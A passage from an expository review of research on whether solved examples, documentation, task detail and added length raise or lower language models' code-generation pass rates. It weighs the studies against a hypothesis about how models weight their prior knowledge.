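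In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on nine million simulated games in which the prior is known exactly. In each game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time unless the lock has changed, in which case only a hammer works. The situation resembles that of a coding agent whose usual library call has just failed. If 5% of locks have changed, each failure of the key multiplies the odds of a changed lock by five, so the probability of a changed lock is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. After the same numbers of failures, the trained models put 22% and 56% of their probability on the hammer.

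Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at the task, made the models favor the better option more strongly. After one failure, when trying the key again is still the better choice, the share on the hammer fell to 10%. After two failures, when switching is better, it rose to 77%.

However, when the original games rarely showed a timely switch, the usual amount of reinforcement learning made the models less likely to switch. When switches made up at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and training cut the hammer's small initial probability by a quarter to a half. These models had about eleven million parameters, far fewer than any commercial model, but the results suggest how a strong but wrong prior could become stronger during training if the model never happens to try the right alternative.

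Large models can also make the opposite mistake and give their priors too little weight. In over ten million trials with twelve models, Kawada and Kellis measured how likely each answer was before and after a message proposed one. They fit the results with

log(final odds) = w × log(prior odds) + evidence,

where w is 1 for a rational reader. All the weights they measured were below 1, and on arithmetic problems they ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. Models discounted their priors more when a value came from a tool than when a user stated it.

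A low weight can flip the sign of the lift even with no penalty for length. Suppose w = 0.4 and the evidence is accurate but weak, favouring the right answer 2 to 1. A model at 50% has no preference to discount, so it rises to 67%. A model at 95% falls to 87%, because it loses more from discounting its own correct view than it gains from the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, it would rise to 97%. With the same low weight but evidence of 10 to 1, it would rise slightly, to 97%. On this account, accurate context harms a knowledgeable model most when it provides very little evidence.

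Kawada and Kellis found that the same evidence helped weaker models and harmed stronger ones, which is close to the hypothesis about prompts. But their messages contained a specific proposed answer, sometimes a wrong one, to problems in areas such as arithmetic, physics and genetics. A library manual rarely contains an answer to the task, so a model may weight documentation differently.

Recognising a wrong answer does not always stop a model from adopting it. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed solution when asked to check it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when asked to solve the problem. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a similar weakness in two open models, a Qwen and a Llama. On questions they could answer correctly without a passage, they were right only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time after reading a wrong one, although the prompt allowed them to use their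 own knowledge.

In other cases, the model relies on its prior knowledge when it should follow the prompt. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B a coded word to decipher. It worked out the letters of "infidel" correctly, one at a time, and then wrote "infield", a more common word. Telling the model not to rely on its prior knowledge improved its answers on some tasks of this kind. The model had to work out the answer in this task, while in the studies where models followed the prompt over their prior knowledge, the prompt stated an answer outright. That difference may explain the conflicting results, but none of these studies tested it directly.

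A longer prompt does not by itself make a model rely less on its prior. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models rely on word frequency, a much cruder prior than knowledge of a programming task. Models relied on it less as they received more coherent text, but their reliance stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words. Larger models generally relied on frequency less, and so did models trained to reason.

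### Length, distraction and other causes of harm

Besides misleading evidence and a discounted prior, there are several ways in which added context might lower a pass rate:

- Length: a model may work less reliably on a long input, whatever the input contains.
- Distraction: irrelevant text may draw the model's attention away from the task.
- Imitation: a model may copy the style or method of a solved example when its own would have been better.
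- Added requirements: instructions may give the model more to do, and so more ways to fail.

Length and distraction are the easiest to study in isolation, because researchers can add text unrelated to the task. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* with several kinds of problem, including the HumanEval coding tasks. For HumanEval, they put the function's opening line and description first, then the filler, then the instruction to complete the function.

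They used three kinds of filler. Essays by the investor Paul Graham add length and distraction, while blank space adds length with very little distraction. Masked filler, which the model cannot attend to, only widens the gap between the two parts of the task. Masking requires access to a model's internals, so they used it only on two small open models.

| Model | Filler | HumanEval score, no filler | Change at 7,500 tokens | Change at 15,000 | Change at 30,000 |
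|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | masked | 57.3% | −22.0 | −16.5 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | masked | 34.8% | −8.5 | −10.4 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o | blank space | 68.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | blank space | 86.0% | −11.0 | −2.5 | −1.8 |

A token is a word or part of a word, so 7,500 tokens is about the length of a long magazine article. The small models' performance dropped a lot. In separate tests with essay filler, they could usually repeat the problem word for word at lengths where they could no longer solve it, so failure to find the task was not the main reason for the drop.

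The commercial models' scores fell much less. GPT-4o's drop at 30,000 tokens amounts to five of the 164 problems. Gemini's score fell 11 points at 7,500 tokens but only 2.5 at 15,000, so length alone cannot explain the drop. The masked results for Llama may also overstate the problem, because masking creates an input unlike any that a model receives in training or in use. Llama's score fell 50 points with masking, compared with 19.4 with blank space of the same length.

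The effects of length and distraction are easier to separate on the grade-school maths problems in the same study. At 7,500 tokens, masked filler lowered Mistral's score by about 5 points, while essays lowered it by 27, so most of the drop with essays came from the readable text rather than its length. Asking the model to repeat the problem first, and then to solve it from that repetition alone, recovered much of the loss. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%.

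Coding prompts rarely contain essays by an investor. Context added in real use is related to the task. It could do less harm than the essays, because some of it is useful, or more harm, because a model can more easily mistake it for part of the task.

These results bear on the 6-point drop in the worked example, which was the same for every task. In this study, length lowered scores most for the weaker models. If that holds more widely, length does the most harm where prior knowledge tends to be shallow, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis requires. Du and colleagues did not compare familiar with unfamiliar coding tasks for the same model, so the drop might still differ between them. But GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored no lower on HumanEval with 15,000 tokens of blank space, and most rich prompts are shorter than that. If a strong model does worse on a familiar task after reading a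 few pages of context, the cause is more likely to be the content of those pages than their length.

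## Solved examples in the prompt

A solved example pairs a task like the one at hand with a program that solves it. It can show a model the syntax of an unfamiliar language, the expected form of an answer or a way to solve the problem. If it comes from the same project as the task, it can also show functions that the task statement doesn't mention. A model that already knows all of this should gain nothing from the example and, according to the hypothesis, should perform worse with it.

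### From esoteric languages to Python

Sharma and Chopra tested solved examples at both ends of the range of prior knowledge. For each esoteric language in EsoLang-Bench, they compared a prompt containing the full documentation with the same prompt plus three solved problems. The examples came from the easiest tier, covered loops, arithmetic, and input and output, and did not reveal any test problems. The average gain was 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.505), so a difference at least this large would occur about half the time if the examples had no effect.

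The paper's scores for individual languages imply an even smaller gain. Five models attempted 80 problems in each of five languages, or 2,000 attempts per condition. They solved 26 without examples and 31 with them, a gain of 0.25 percentage points. The entire gain comes from GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, which went from two solved problems to seven. The other combinations of model and language total 24 solved problems both with and without examples.

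In a separate run without examples, GPT-5.4 also solved seven Befunge-98 problems when given eight attempts at each. The examples may therefore only have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but the two runs used different sampling settings, so the match may be a coincidence.

Examples helped much more in Pyth, a language for writing very short programs, which its interpreter translates into Python. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) reports that adding solved examples raised accuracy from 16.67% to 30.82%. In Minipy, another relative of Python, examples raised accuracy on HumanEval from 51% to 65%.

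A DeepSeek model first attempted the benchmark's problems, people checked its solutions, and the correct ones went into later prompts for similar problems. These examples probably resemble the test problems more closely than Sharma and Chopra's three examples did, because they come from the same benchmark.

Three solved examples did not change the scores in Python or JavaScript. With or without examples, the four models in Sharma and Chopra's breakdown failed two of 320 attempts in each language. The scores could hardly have risen, but they could have fallen a long way, and the hypothesis predicts a fall here. The problems may have been too easy to reveal one, since a model can get somewhat worse and still solve easy problems.

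| Language | Without the added examples | With them | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five esoteric languages | 1.30% | 1.55% | +0.25 |
| Pyth | 16.7% | 30.8% | +14.1 |
| Minipy | 51% | 65% | +14 |
| Python | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0 |

Lift is largest in the middle, as the Bayesian account of prompts predicts. But the rows come from two studies that used different models, problems and ways of choosing examples, so prior knowledge is only one possible reason for the pattern.

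### Do examples teach, or only remind?

Sharma and Chopra conclude that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and add little to it. On this reading, a Pyth example helps because the model can connect it to Python. Brainfuck's row of memory cells and Befunge's grid have no counterpart in the languages a model has learned well, so an example has little to activate.

Scores so close to zero could hide real learning, because a program counts as solved only if it passes all six tests. If three examples got a model to write valid Whitespace for the first time, but the programs still printed wrong answers, the score would stay at 0%.

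Even allowing for the floor effect, the examples seem to have helped less in the esoteric languages than in Pyth, in relative terms. On Pyth, they multiplied the odds of success by about 2.2. The same factor would have raised the number of problems solved in the esoteric languages from 26 to roughly 55, but the actual number was 31. This calculation is crude because it treats all problems as equally hard.

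Still, examples can sometimes teach a model something new. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better in PyLang, the invented language, when the prompt included snippets of working code and a rule about indexing as well as the specification. It must have learned something from these additions, although PyLang's resemblance to C and JavaScript helped.

A model that scores zero with three examples may still be able to learn the language. In the follow-up by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in Whitespace and Shakespeare without solved examples once it could run its code. Three short programs may contain too little of an unfamiliar language for a model to learn it.

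### When examples lower the pass rate

*An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* reports the largest losses from examples. It tests OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's family of open code models. The tasks are 230 Java and 230 Python functions from CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real projects.

Each model was tested under three conditions: with no examples, with the same three general examples for every task, and with three retrieved examples. A search program retrieved the three closest matches to each task from a collection of 100,000 examples per language.

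With a minimal system prompt, GPT-OSS-20B solved 39.57% of the Java tasks without examples. Adding the fixed examples lowered that to 14.35%, a drop of 25 points, or 58 tasks. Its best score without examples was 42.17%, but that run used a longer system prompt, so comparing against it would overstate the effect of the examples.

The table gives all four models' pass rates under the minimal system prompt.

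| Model | Java, no examples | Java, fixed | Java, retrieved | Python, no examples | Python, fixed | Python, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 32.6% | 29.6% | 26.1% | 18.7% | 17.8% | 17.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 32.6% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 19.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 37.4% | 7.0% | 17.8% | 23.9% | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.6% | 14.3% | 26.1% | 20.9% | 22.2% | 20.9% |

Retrieved examples halved the drop in GPT-OSS-20B's score. When the system prompt also told the model to follow the given signature, handle invalid input and reason before writing, it scored 40.87% with retrieved examples, almost the same as with that system prompt and no examples (40.43%). Better examples and instructions therefore removed the harm without producing a gain. Retrieval did not help Qwen 7B, which scored slightly lower with retrieved examples than with fixed ones.

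Whether the contrast between Java and Python fits the hypothesis depends on how one measures prior knowledge. Models have seen a great deal of Python in training, so if the measure is training data, the harm should appear in Python, where there was hardly any. If the measure is the bare pass rate, the contrast fits, because the models did better on the Java tasks and the harm occurred there. But the two sets of tasks come from different projects, so the Java tasks may simply have been easier. A bare pass rate below 40% also doesn't suggest that a model knows its task well.

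Within the Qwen family, the larger models lost more: 3 points for 1.5B, 20 for 7B and 30 for 32B. This trend does not clearly support the hypothesis, because Qwen 1.5B and 7B had the same bare pass rate in Java but lost very different amounts. Qwen 32B also ended up far below the smallest model, so a higher bare pass rate alone does not explain its larger loss.

Imitation explains these results better. The second system prompt adds one rule to the minimal one, which is to keep to the function signature and output type in the task. Without examples, this rule made no difference to Qwen 32B's score in Java and raised GPT-OSS-20B's by under 3 points. With fixed examples, it raised Qwen's score by 10 points and GPT-OSS's by 6, and with retrieved examples by 13 and 11. The rule seems to have mattered mostly when the prompt also contained functions with other signatures.

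Larger models' performance might drop more because they pick up patterns from examples more readily, as Pan and colleagues found on tasks outside programming. Java is also stricter than Python about types, so a copied convention is more likely to stop a program from compiling. The study tested neither explanation directly.

GPT-OSS-20B could still write correct programs with the fixed examples in its prompt. Given five attempts at each Java task, it solved 45.65% at least once with the examples and 48.70% without them. Qwen 32B recovered much less, solving 22.17% with the examples and 42.61% without them.

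### Do plain examples add noise for strong models?

*CL4SE* comes closer to a direct test because it gives the same problems to models of different strength. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B ten times on a collection of problems from the programming site LeetCode and kept the 30% that it solved least often, which left 636. They tested five models on these with no examples, with plain examples (a problem and its solution), and with examples that also explained the reasoning.

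| Model | No examples | Plain examples | Explained examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50.16% | 61.47% | 64.78% |
| Qwen-Coder-Plus | 53.46% | 59.28% | 59.91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.01% | 70.12% | 73.12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.90% | 72.27% | 77.99% |
| Qwen3-Max | 78.46% | 77.99% | 78.14% |

The three weaker models gained 6 to 11 points from plain examples, and the two stronger ones lost a little. *CL4SE* infers that plain examples give strong models little guidance and may add noise. Qwen3-Max, the paper's main case, lost three problems out of 636, and DeepSeek-V3 lost about ten. Losses this small are much better evidence that the benefit of examples shrinks for stronger models than that examples hurt them.

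A second experiment, which varied the number of explained examples from one to five, gives somewhat better evidence of harm. Qwen3-Max scored below its zero-shot result every time, by 2.2 points on average and by 3.5 with four examples. However, all five comparisons use the same zero-shot run, so if that run happened to go well, they would all show a loss.

DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly lower with plain examples than with none, but 4 points higher than with none when the examples included explanations. The 5.72-point gain that the paper highlights is the difference between the model's scores with plain and explained examples. For every model, the score with explained examples matches its best result across the different numbers of examples. If the plain scores were not chosen the same way, the comparison favours explanations.

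Qwen3-Max may have gained nothing from the explanations because it helped produce them. The researchers used it to extract correct solution ideas from LeetCode's user discussions, so it could probably have worked out most of what the explanations contained itself.

A second experiment on LeetCode problems found no such benefit for weaker models. In *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four models five solved problems each, selected by similar wording or by the algorithm they required. Averaged over the five selection methods, Python scores fell by 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest model, and by 3.5 and 4.0 points for the two weakest, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o-mini gained 0.9 points. The examples did the most harm to the models that knew least, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

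Differences in the bare pass rate cannot explain why the two studies found different results. Qwen-Coder-Plus started at 53% in *CL4SE* and gained about 6 points from plain examples, while Qwen2.5-32B started at 55% in the work of Li and colleagues and gained nothing. The studies used different problems and may have used different kinds of bare prompts. Li and colleagues always supplied starter code and described the answer format. If the bare prompt in *CL4SE* was less explicit, the examples could have helped its weaker models by showing what an answer should look like.

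### Five examples or six hundred

Current models can read prompts long enough to hold hundreds of examples. *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three Gemini models translated programs between six languages with 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 examples in the prompt. Each model translated 200 programs for each of 30 language pairs at each prompt size, for 90,000 translations in total. The longest prompts averaged about 550,000 tokens.

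The paper reports that functional correctness peaks at 5 to 25 examples and then declines. Its measure, which it calls pass@1, is the share of translations that compile, so a program can count as correct and still do the wrong thing. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 53.8% with no examples to 61.8% with 25, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 57.4% to 61.8%. Both scored lower with 625 examples.

When the models translated Python into C++, 97% of the results compiled, but only 475 of 2,899 (16%) gave the right output on every test. So the peak shows mainly that a few examples help a model write code that compiles.

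Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also sorted the translations by their first point of failure, a stricter measure. Successful translations level off and then decline by this measure too, while crashes and wrong outputs become more common. The compilation test figures do not measure the size of this decline.

Performance rises and then falls as examples are added, even in translation between similar languages such as Java and C#, where the models did best. The paper describes no smaller initial gain or earlier decline for these easier translations, as one would expect if strong prior knowledge made examples harmful. The examples were a random sample, so a prompt with 625 of them contained mostly irrelevant code. The Gemini models are also old by now, and newer ones may perform better with long prompts.

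### Which parts of an example matter

Examples can supply facts that general training would not provide. Li and colleagues tested this on DevEval, a benchmark where models complete functions in real Python projects. Instead of solved problems, they gave the models five pieces of code from the same project. Qwen2.5-32B's score rose from 15.21% to 36.79% with code that a search program selected as relevant, but only to 16.75% with code picked at random.

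In one task, Qwen2.5-32B had to write a function that returns an identifier for a piece of software. Without help, it joined the two stored values with a colon. The retrieved code included a test from the project, which showed that the identifier should begin with "urn:xmpp:caps#" and that the second value needed a particular encoding. With the test in the prompt, the model got both right. It could already write this kind of function and lacked only the project's format, which it could not have guessed.

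To find out which information mattered, Li and colleagues started with a simple keyword search that often missed the relevant code, then added one test for the target function and the names of the functions and variables in the reference solution. On 586 tasks, these additions raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 22.18% to 28.67% and GPT-4o-mini's from 19.62% to 27.65%. On the full set of tasks, stating where each piece of code belonged in the project raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 26.70% to 30.34%.

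Some of this improvement comes from supplying missing requirements rather than missing programming knowledge. A test of the target function is part of its specification, and the names from the reference solution are hints about the answer.

The researchers also added function and variable names to the LeetCode prompts, but this helped little or not at all. GPT-4o-mini went from 40.33% to 41.44% in Python and Qwen2.5-32B from 54.97% to 53.59%, and neither change was statistically significant. LeetCode solutions mostly use standard functions that a model already knows, and the names of local variables are arbitrary. So similar information helped the same models when it was new and made no clear difference when it was not. This is what one would expect if lift merely shrinks as prior knowledge grows.

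Names inside the example code matter a great deal, at least when the example is close to the answer. Li and colleagues tested this on LeetCode by putting the correct solution to the target problem in the prompt and then altering it. GPT-4o-mini solved 39.78% of the Python problems without the solution and only 78.45% with it.

Removing the indentation from the solution barely changed this score (77.62%), even though Python programs do not run without it. Replacing the variable names with "var0", "var1" and so on lowered it to 61.88%, and replacing them with common names unrelated to their purpose lowered it to 56.08%. Because the example was the answer itself, these figures measure how well the model recognised and reused a solution, not how well it learned a method from another problem. But on DevEval, where the examples were other code from the project, replacing both function and variable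 names with meaningless ones also lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score, from 36.79% to 26.91%.

Models made little use of the methods in solved problems. Li and colleagues compared the LeetCode programs that models wrote with and without retrieved examples, and found no sign that the programs written with examples resembled those examples more closely. In the Java experiments, models appeared to imitate the examples. The results may differ because the LeetCode prompts fixed the form of the answer in advance.

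Working code that a model can call may be more useful than an example it has to learn from. Sharma and colleagues gave weaker agents the methods that Claude Opus 4.6 had used on the esoteric languages. Written advice alone, such as generating programs from reusable parts and testing them locally, made little difference. When the agents also received a small Python library of those parts, with no solved problems in it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 to 64 of 80 Brainfuck problems solved, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, stayed near zero with both.

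## Task detail and documentation

A sentence added to a prompt can supply information the model could not otherwise have, or restate information it already has. New information should help any model that lacks it, however well that model programs, while rewording can only help a model use what it already has. Many detailed prompts do both, which makes it hard to tell why they work.

### Missing facts and better wording

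In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of a prompt's information from the effect of its wording, using 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. In one task, a function has to compute a grocery bill with tax. A student described the calculation correctly, but the program failed because the tests expected an answer with at most two decimal places. The student added a sentence about this limit, and the next program passed.

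The researchers changed the words students used for 12 programming concepts, for example replacing "integers" with "whole numbers", and had two Llama models write programs from the prompts before and after each change. Some changes lowered the pass rate, but correcting a student's vocabulary rarely raised it. Prompts that left out a needed fact almost always failed.

In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built "knowledge-gated" tasks around rules that a model could not guess. A model might guess that a bill needs rounding, but not that the denominator of a baseline is 235 rather than 240, as one of the rules specifies. The instruction mentions only an "established in-house specification", and a separate file of a few kilobytes contains the rules. Some files also supply difficult algorithms that a model could in principle work out.

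Claude Opus 4.8, working as a coding agent, attempted each of fifteen tasks five times with the file and five times without it. It passed 68% of attempts with the file and none without it. On one task, the researchers also tried a plausible file with incorrect rules, and all five attempts failed.

The zero is by design, as it is for an invented programming language. The 68% is more informative, because about a third of attempts failed even though the agent had the rules. Qwen3.6-Plus, running in different agent software, passed only 22.7% of attempts with the same files, so its lift was at most 22.7 points. Neither model could have known the private rules, yet the rules raised the stronger setup's pass rate by about three times as much. Comparing weak and strong models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of prior knowledge, because a weak model may also be worse at using what it reads.

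### From a function's name to a full description

Zi, Menon and Guha varied the amount of detail more finely with a method they call PartialOrderEval. They applied it to HumanEval and to ParEval, a set of scientific programming problems. ParEval includes 60 problems in ordinary C++ and 60 that use OpenMP, an interface for splitting work among processors that share memory.

For each problem, GPT-4.1 wrote a step-by-step description of the reference solution without copying its code. Zi and colleagues then produced shorter versions by summarising the description in 10 to 200 words, dropping paragraphs or cutting blocks of sentences. The shortest version omitted the description and kept only the function's opening line and any code the function depended on. The table shows pass rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

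| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Original benchmark prompt | 86.6% | 66.7% |
| 200-word summary | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full description | 86.0% | 96.7% |

On HumanEval, the pass rate rose quickly as the task description got longer. It was 79.9% with a 50-word summary, and a 100-word summary did as well as the full description. On the OpenMP problems, the pass rate was still rising at 200 words. The ordinary C++ problems fell in between, with a pass rate of 90.0% at 150 words and 98.3% with the full description.

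Which set benefits more from detail depends on the baseline. The 30-point gain on OpenMP and the lack of a gain on HumanEval, mentioned earlier, are relative to the original prompts. Compared with no description, the full description added 48 points on OpenMP and 58 on HumanEval. The original prompt is the fairer baseline, since a model that sees only a function's name has to guess the task.

The last step in the table looks like the reversal the hypothesis predicts. With the full description, the model solved ten fewer HumanEval problems and ten more OpenMP problems than with the 200-word summary. Zi and colleagues suggest that very wordy prompts may confuse a model on easy tasks.

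There are reasons to doubt this. The revisions described earlier affected 19 of the 60 OpenMP descriptions and inflate the final gain. On HumanEval, the 200-word score is the highest of several scores, each based on one program per problem, so some of the drop after it may be due to chance. With the full description, the model solved one fewer problem than with the original prompt.

Results for models of different sizes do not support the hypothesis either. The next table compares the original prompts to detailed descriptions with a random fifth of their paragraphs removed.

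| Problems | 1.5B model, original | 1.5B, detailed | 14B model, original | 14B, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 65.9% | 58.7% | 86.6% | 74.7% |
| ParEval, ordinary C++ | 51.7% | 63.7% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| ParEval, OpenMP | 30.0% | 42.9% | 66.7% | 76.7% |

Both models scored lower on HumanEval, probably because some of the missing paragraphs contained requirements. On ParEval, both gained 10 to 13 points. The small model did not gain clearly more than the large one, which suggests that detail does not help a less knowledgeable model much more than a more knowledgeable one.

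Zi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the contents of the summaries. Longer summaries more often specified inputs and outputs, edge cases and the steps of a solution. Mentions of particular algorithms or data structures increased less. The labels don't show which details raised the pass rate, and the researchers call for experiments that remove one kind of detail at a time. Inputs, outputs and edge cases are requirements, whereas a list of steps supplies part of the solution. The 30-point gain on OpenMP could have come from either, so it doesn't show that the model lacked knowledge of parallel programming.

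### Scientific background

*SciCode* (2024) is a benchmark of research problems from fields such as physics and biology. Scientists wrote an optional background text for each step of a problem. In the original experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the steps without the background and 35.4% with it. GPT-4-Turbo gained the most, 10.8 percentage points.

Those scores were low partly because the models were weaker, but also because the benchmark had defects. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked all 65 test problems and found 192 defects that caused the tests to reject correct solutions. After they fixed the benchmark, the scores of twelve recent models, all with the background, rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. The most common scientific defect was a convention that the reference answer relied on but the prompt didn't state. In one problem, the tests accepted only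 answers that included a final step that just flips some signs, although that step is optional in standard practice.

Hu and colleagues also ran five models on the corrected problems with and without the background. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows how much the background multiplied the odds of solving a step.

| Model | Without background | With background | Lift | Odds multiplied by |
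|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 95.1% | +12.5 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9% | 92.3% | +10.4 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5% | 97.2% | +16.7 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1% | 90.2% | +22.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8% | 83.7% | +20.9 | 3.0 |

The background helped every model, including those that already solved four in five steps. The three stronger models gained fewer percentage points, but their gains were not smaller when measured in odds, so the difference may only reflect how little room they had below 100%.

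The researchers then examined 31 steps that at least two of the three stronger models failed without the background and passed with it. Sometimes the background supplied a fact, such as that a photon that scatters backwards transfers momentum 2k, not k. Sometimes it gave a derivation that the models could not reliably reconstruct. In other cases the models already used the right method but made small bookkeeping errors, and the background acted as a check.

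In one case, the models had a strong but wrong prior. The problem statement gave an unusual version of some equations for simulating physical systems, but all three models programmed the textbook version. They used the unusual version once the background repeated it at the point where they had to implement it. The repetition gave the models no new information, so a rich prompt can also help by making a model act on something it has already read.

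### Rare libraries

Documentation should help most with a library that a model has hardly seen. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four less common Python libraries, each found in fewer than 100,000 public code files. Documentation raised the models' success by 83% to 220% in relative terms.

These figures are an upper limit because the researchers made each task by removing one line from an example in the documentation, then included documentation that still contained that line in the prompt. The example code helped more than the descriptions or parameter lists, which is unsurprising because it included the answer. Documentation also helped with Pandas, which appears in 5.3 million files, so the benefit did not reverse for a familiar library.

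*DeepGroundRepair* (2026) describes a more selective approach by Jain and colleagues, who found that documentation can reduce invented calls to rarely used functions. They proposed retrieving it based on whether a function exists and how confident the model is. This would keep documentation for functions the model already knows out of the prompt, which makes sense even if the extra text does no harm.

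### Libraries that changed

A changed library is harder, because the model has already learned how the library used to work. Stating the version in the prompt helps only if the model remembers which features belong to which version. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write code for a stated version of a library. The best models of the time solved only 48–51% of the 328 problems, even though most of the versions were old enough for the models to have seen them in training. In one problem, the prompt asked for a chart using version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a plotting library, and GPT-4o mini used a parameter called `bw`, which that version had replaced with two others.

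Documentation can supply that information directly. In Ashik and colleagues' study of library changes, adding documentation to the short note raised the share of programs that adopted the change from about 75% to 93%.

The researchers also sorted the failures that remained when the prompt included documentation and told the model to reason and then check its own code. Of 2,970 programs, 195 did not adopt the change. In 56 of these, the model used the old function, alone or mixed with the new one, and in another 82 it ignored what the note required. For example, GPT-4o mini had to demonstrate a new NumPy function called `unique_values`, but it called the older `unique` and used the new name for a variable. Even if both groups count as a return to old usage, this happened in less than 5% of programs.

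Using the new version incorrectly was a bigger problem. Another 781 programs adopted the change but did not run. About a quarter of those passed the wrong parameters to the right function, and nearly half failed for reasons unrelated to the change.

The results for GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in the study, are close to a direct test of the hypothesis. The table shows how many programs both adopted the change and ran.

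| Kind of change | Note only | Note and documentation | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed or due for removal, with a replacement | 25 of 45 | 40 of 45 | +33 |
| Existing function modified | 94 of 128 | 87 of 128 | −5 |
| New function added | 34 of 97 | 68 of 97 | +35 |

Documentation doubled the model's success with functions it had never seen, but slightly lowered it with familiar functions that had undergone a small change. For the changed functions, the note already described what was new, and most of the documentation covered what the model already knew.

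This is the predicted change of sign, but the evidence is weak. The loss is seven programs. Of the other ten models, nine improved on modified functions and one, CodeLlama-13B, got much worse. The test also checks only whether a program runs, so a model that used the documentation to attempt a more complex call could score lower than one that wrote trivial code.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, report much more resistance. They told each model that a function it had used in its own solution was deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using it. Llama models with one to eight billion parameters mostly kept using the function, although the larger ones complied more often. But the notices were false, and some applied to basic Python operators, so ignoring them was often reasonable.

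In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), allowing deprecated functions raised the pass rate by 3.66 points when the model was given retrieved documentation, the smallest increase among the methods compared. Few of the working programs depended on outdated functions.

Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) built a test set from tasks where GPT-5.4's program failed under at least one of two library versions, so it shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. *Update from Hell* (2026) describes agents running GPT-5.5 that had to upgrade a project after a GitLab library switched its identifiers to a larger integer type. The agents updated one part of the project but left another part converting the identifiers back to the old type. However, the existing code used the old type in many places, so the agents may have copied it from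 there rather than from memory.

### When removing detail helps

If a detail in the prompt can lead a model to recall the wrong solution, removing it should sometimes improve the code. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases with ten models on HumanEval and on 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They altered each prompt by deleting one requirement, using vaguer words and names, or adding typing and formatting errors.

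In one contest problem, the program has to find the shortest route that visits every city in a loop-free road network. The answer is twice the total length of the roads, minus the length of the longest path through the network. With the original prompt, a model subtracted only the longest single road. When the researchers deleted a line stating that no road is longer than a billion units, the model subtracted the longest path and passed. They think the line had led the model to use a memorized shortcut that did not fit the problem.

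On LiveCodeBench, the average pass rate fell by only 0.9 points when a requirement was missing and by 0.2 points with vaguer wording. But individual results changed often in both directions. The counts below cover all ten models, or about 10,550 attempts per row. The last row is calculated from the paper's totals.

| Change to the prompt | Failed before, passed after | Passed before, failed after |
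|---|---|---|
| One requirement deleted | 294 | 387 |
| Vaguer words and names | 411 | 429 |
| Typing and formatting errors | 296 | 338 |

Removing a requirement fixed just under 3% of attempts and broke nearly 4%. Contest problems repeat much of their content across the description, the input format and the worked examples, which probably limited the number of broken attempts.

The last row makes the cue explanation doubtful. Adding typing errors to a prompt removes no requirement, yet it fixed about as many programs as deleting a requirement did. Most of these improvements may have occurred only because a small change to the prompt led the model to write a different program.

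Akli and colleagues argue that the improvements are systematic because some problems improved in several models. With vaguer wording, 69 problems improved in at least two models, compared with about 58 expected if the 411 improvements had fallen on problems at random. With a deleted requirement, 27 problems did, compared with about 32 expected by chance. A misleading cue may well explain individual cases such as the road network, but these counts give little sign that this is common.

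The losses were much larger on HumanEval, whose prompts are short and repeat little. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 95.7% of the problems with the original prompts and 86.0% when one requirement was missing. A model can know a task very well and still need to read all of its requirements, so the predicted harm to strong models cannot apply to this kind of detail.

The same model's score did not drop when the researchers reworded the descriptions but kept the function names. It fell by 7.3 points when they changed the names as well. The original names may have helped the model recall solutions from training, although a name like `intersperse` also gives more information about the task than `place_between`.

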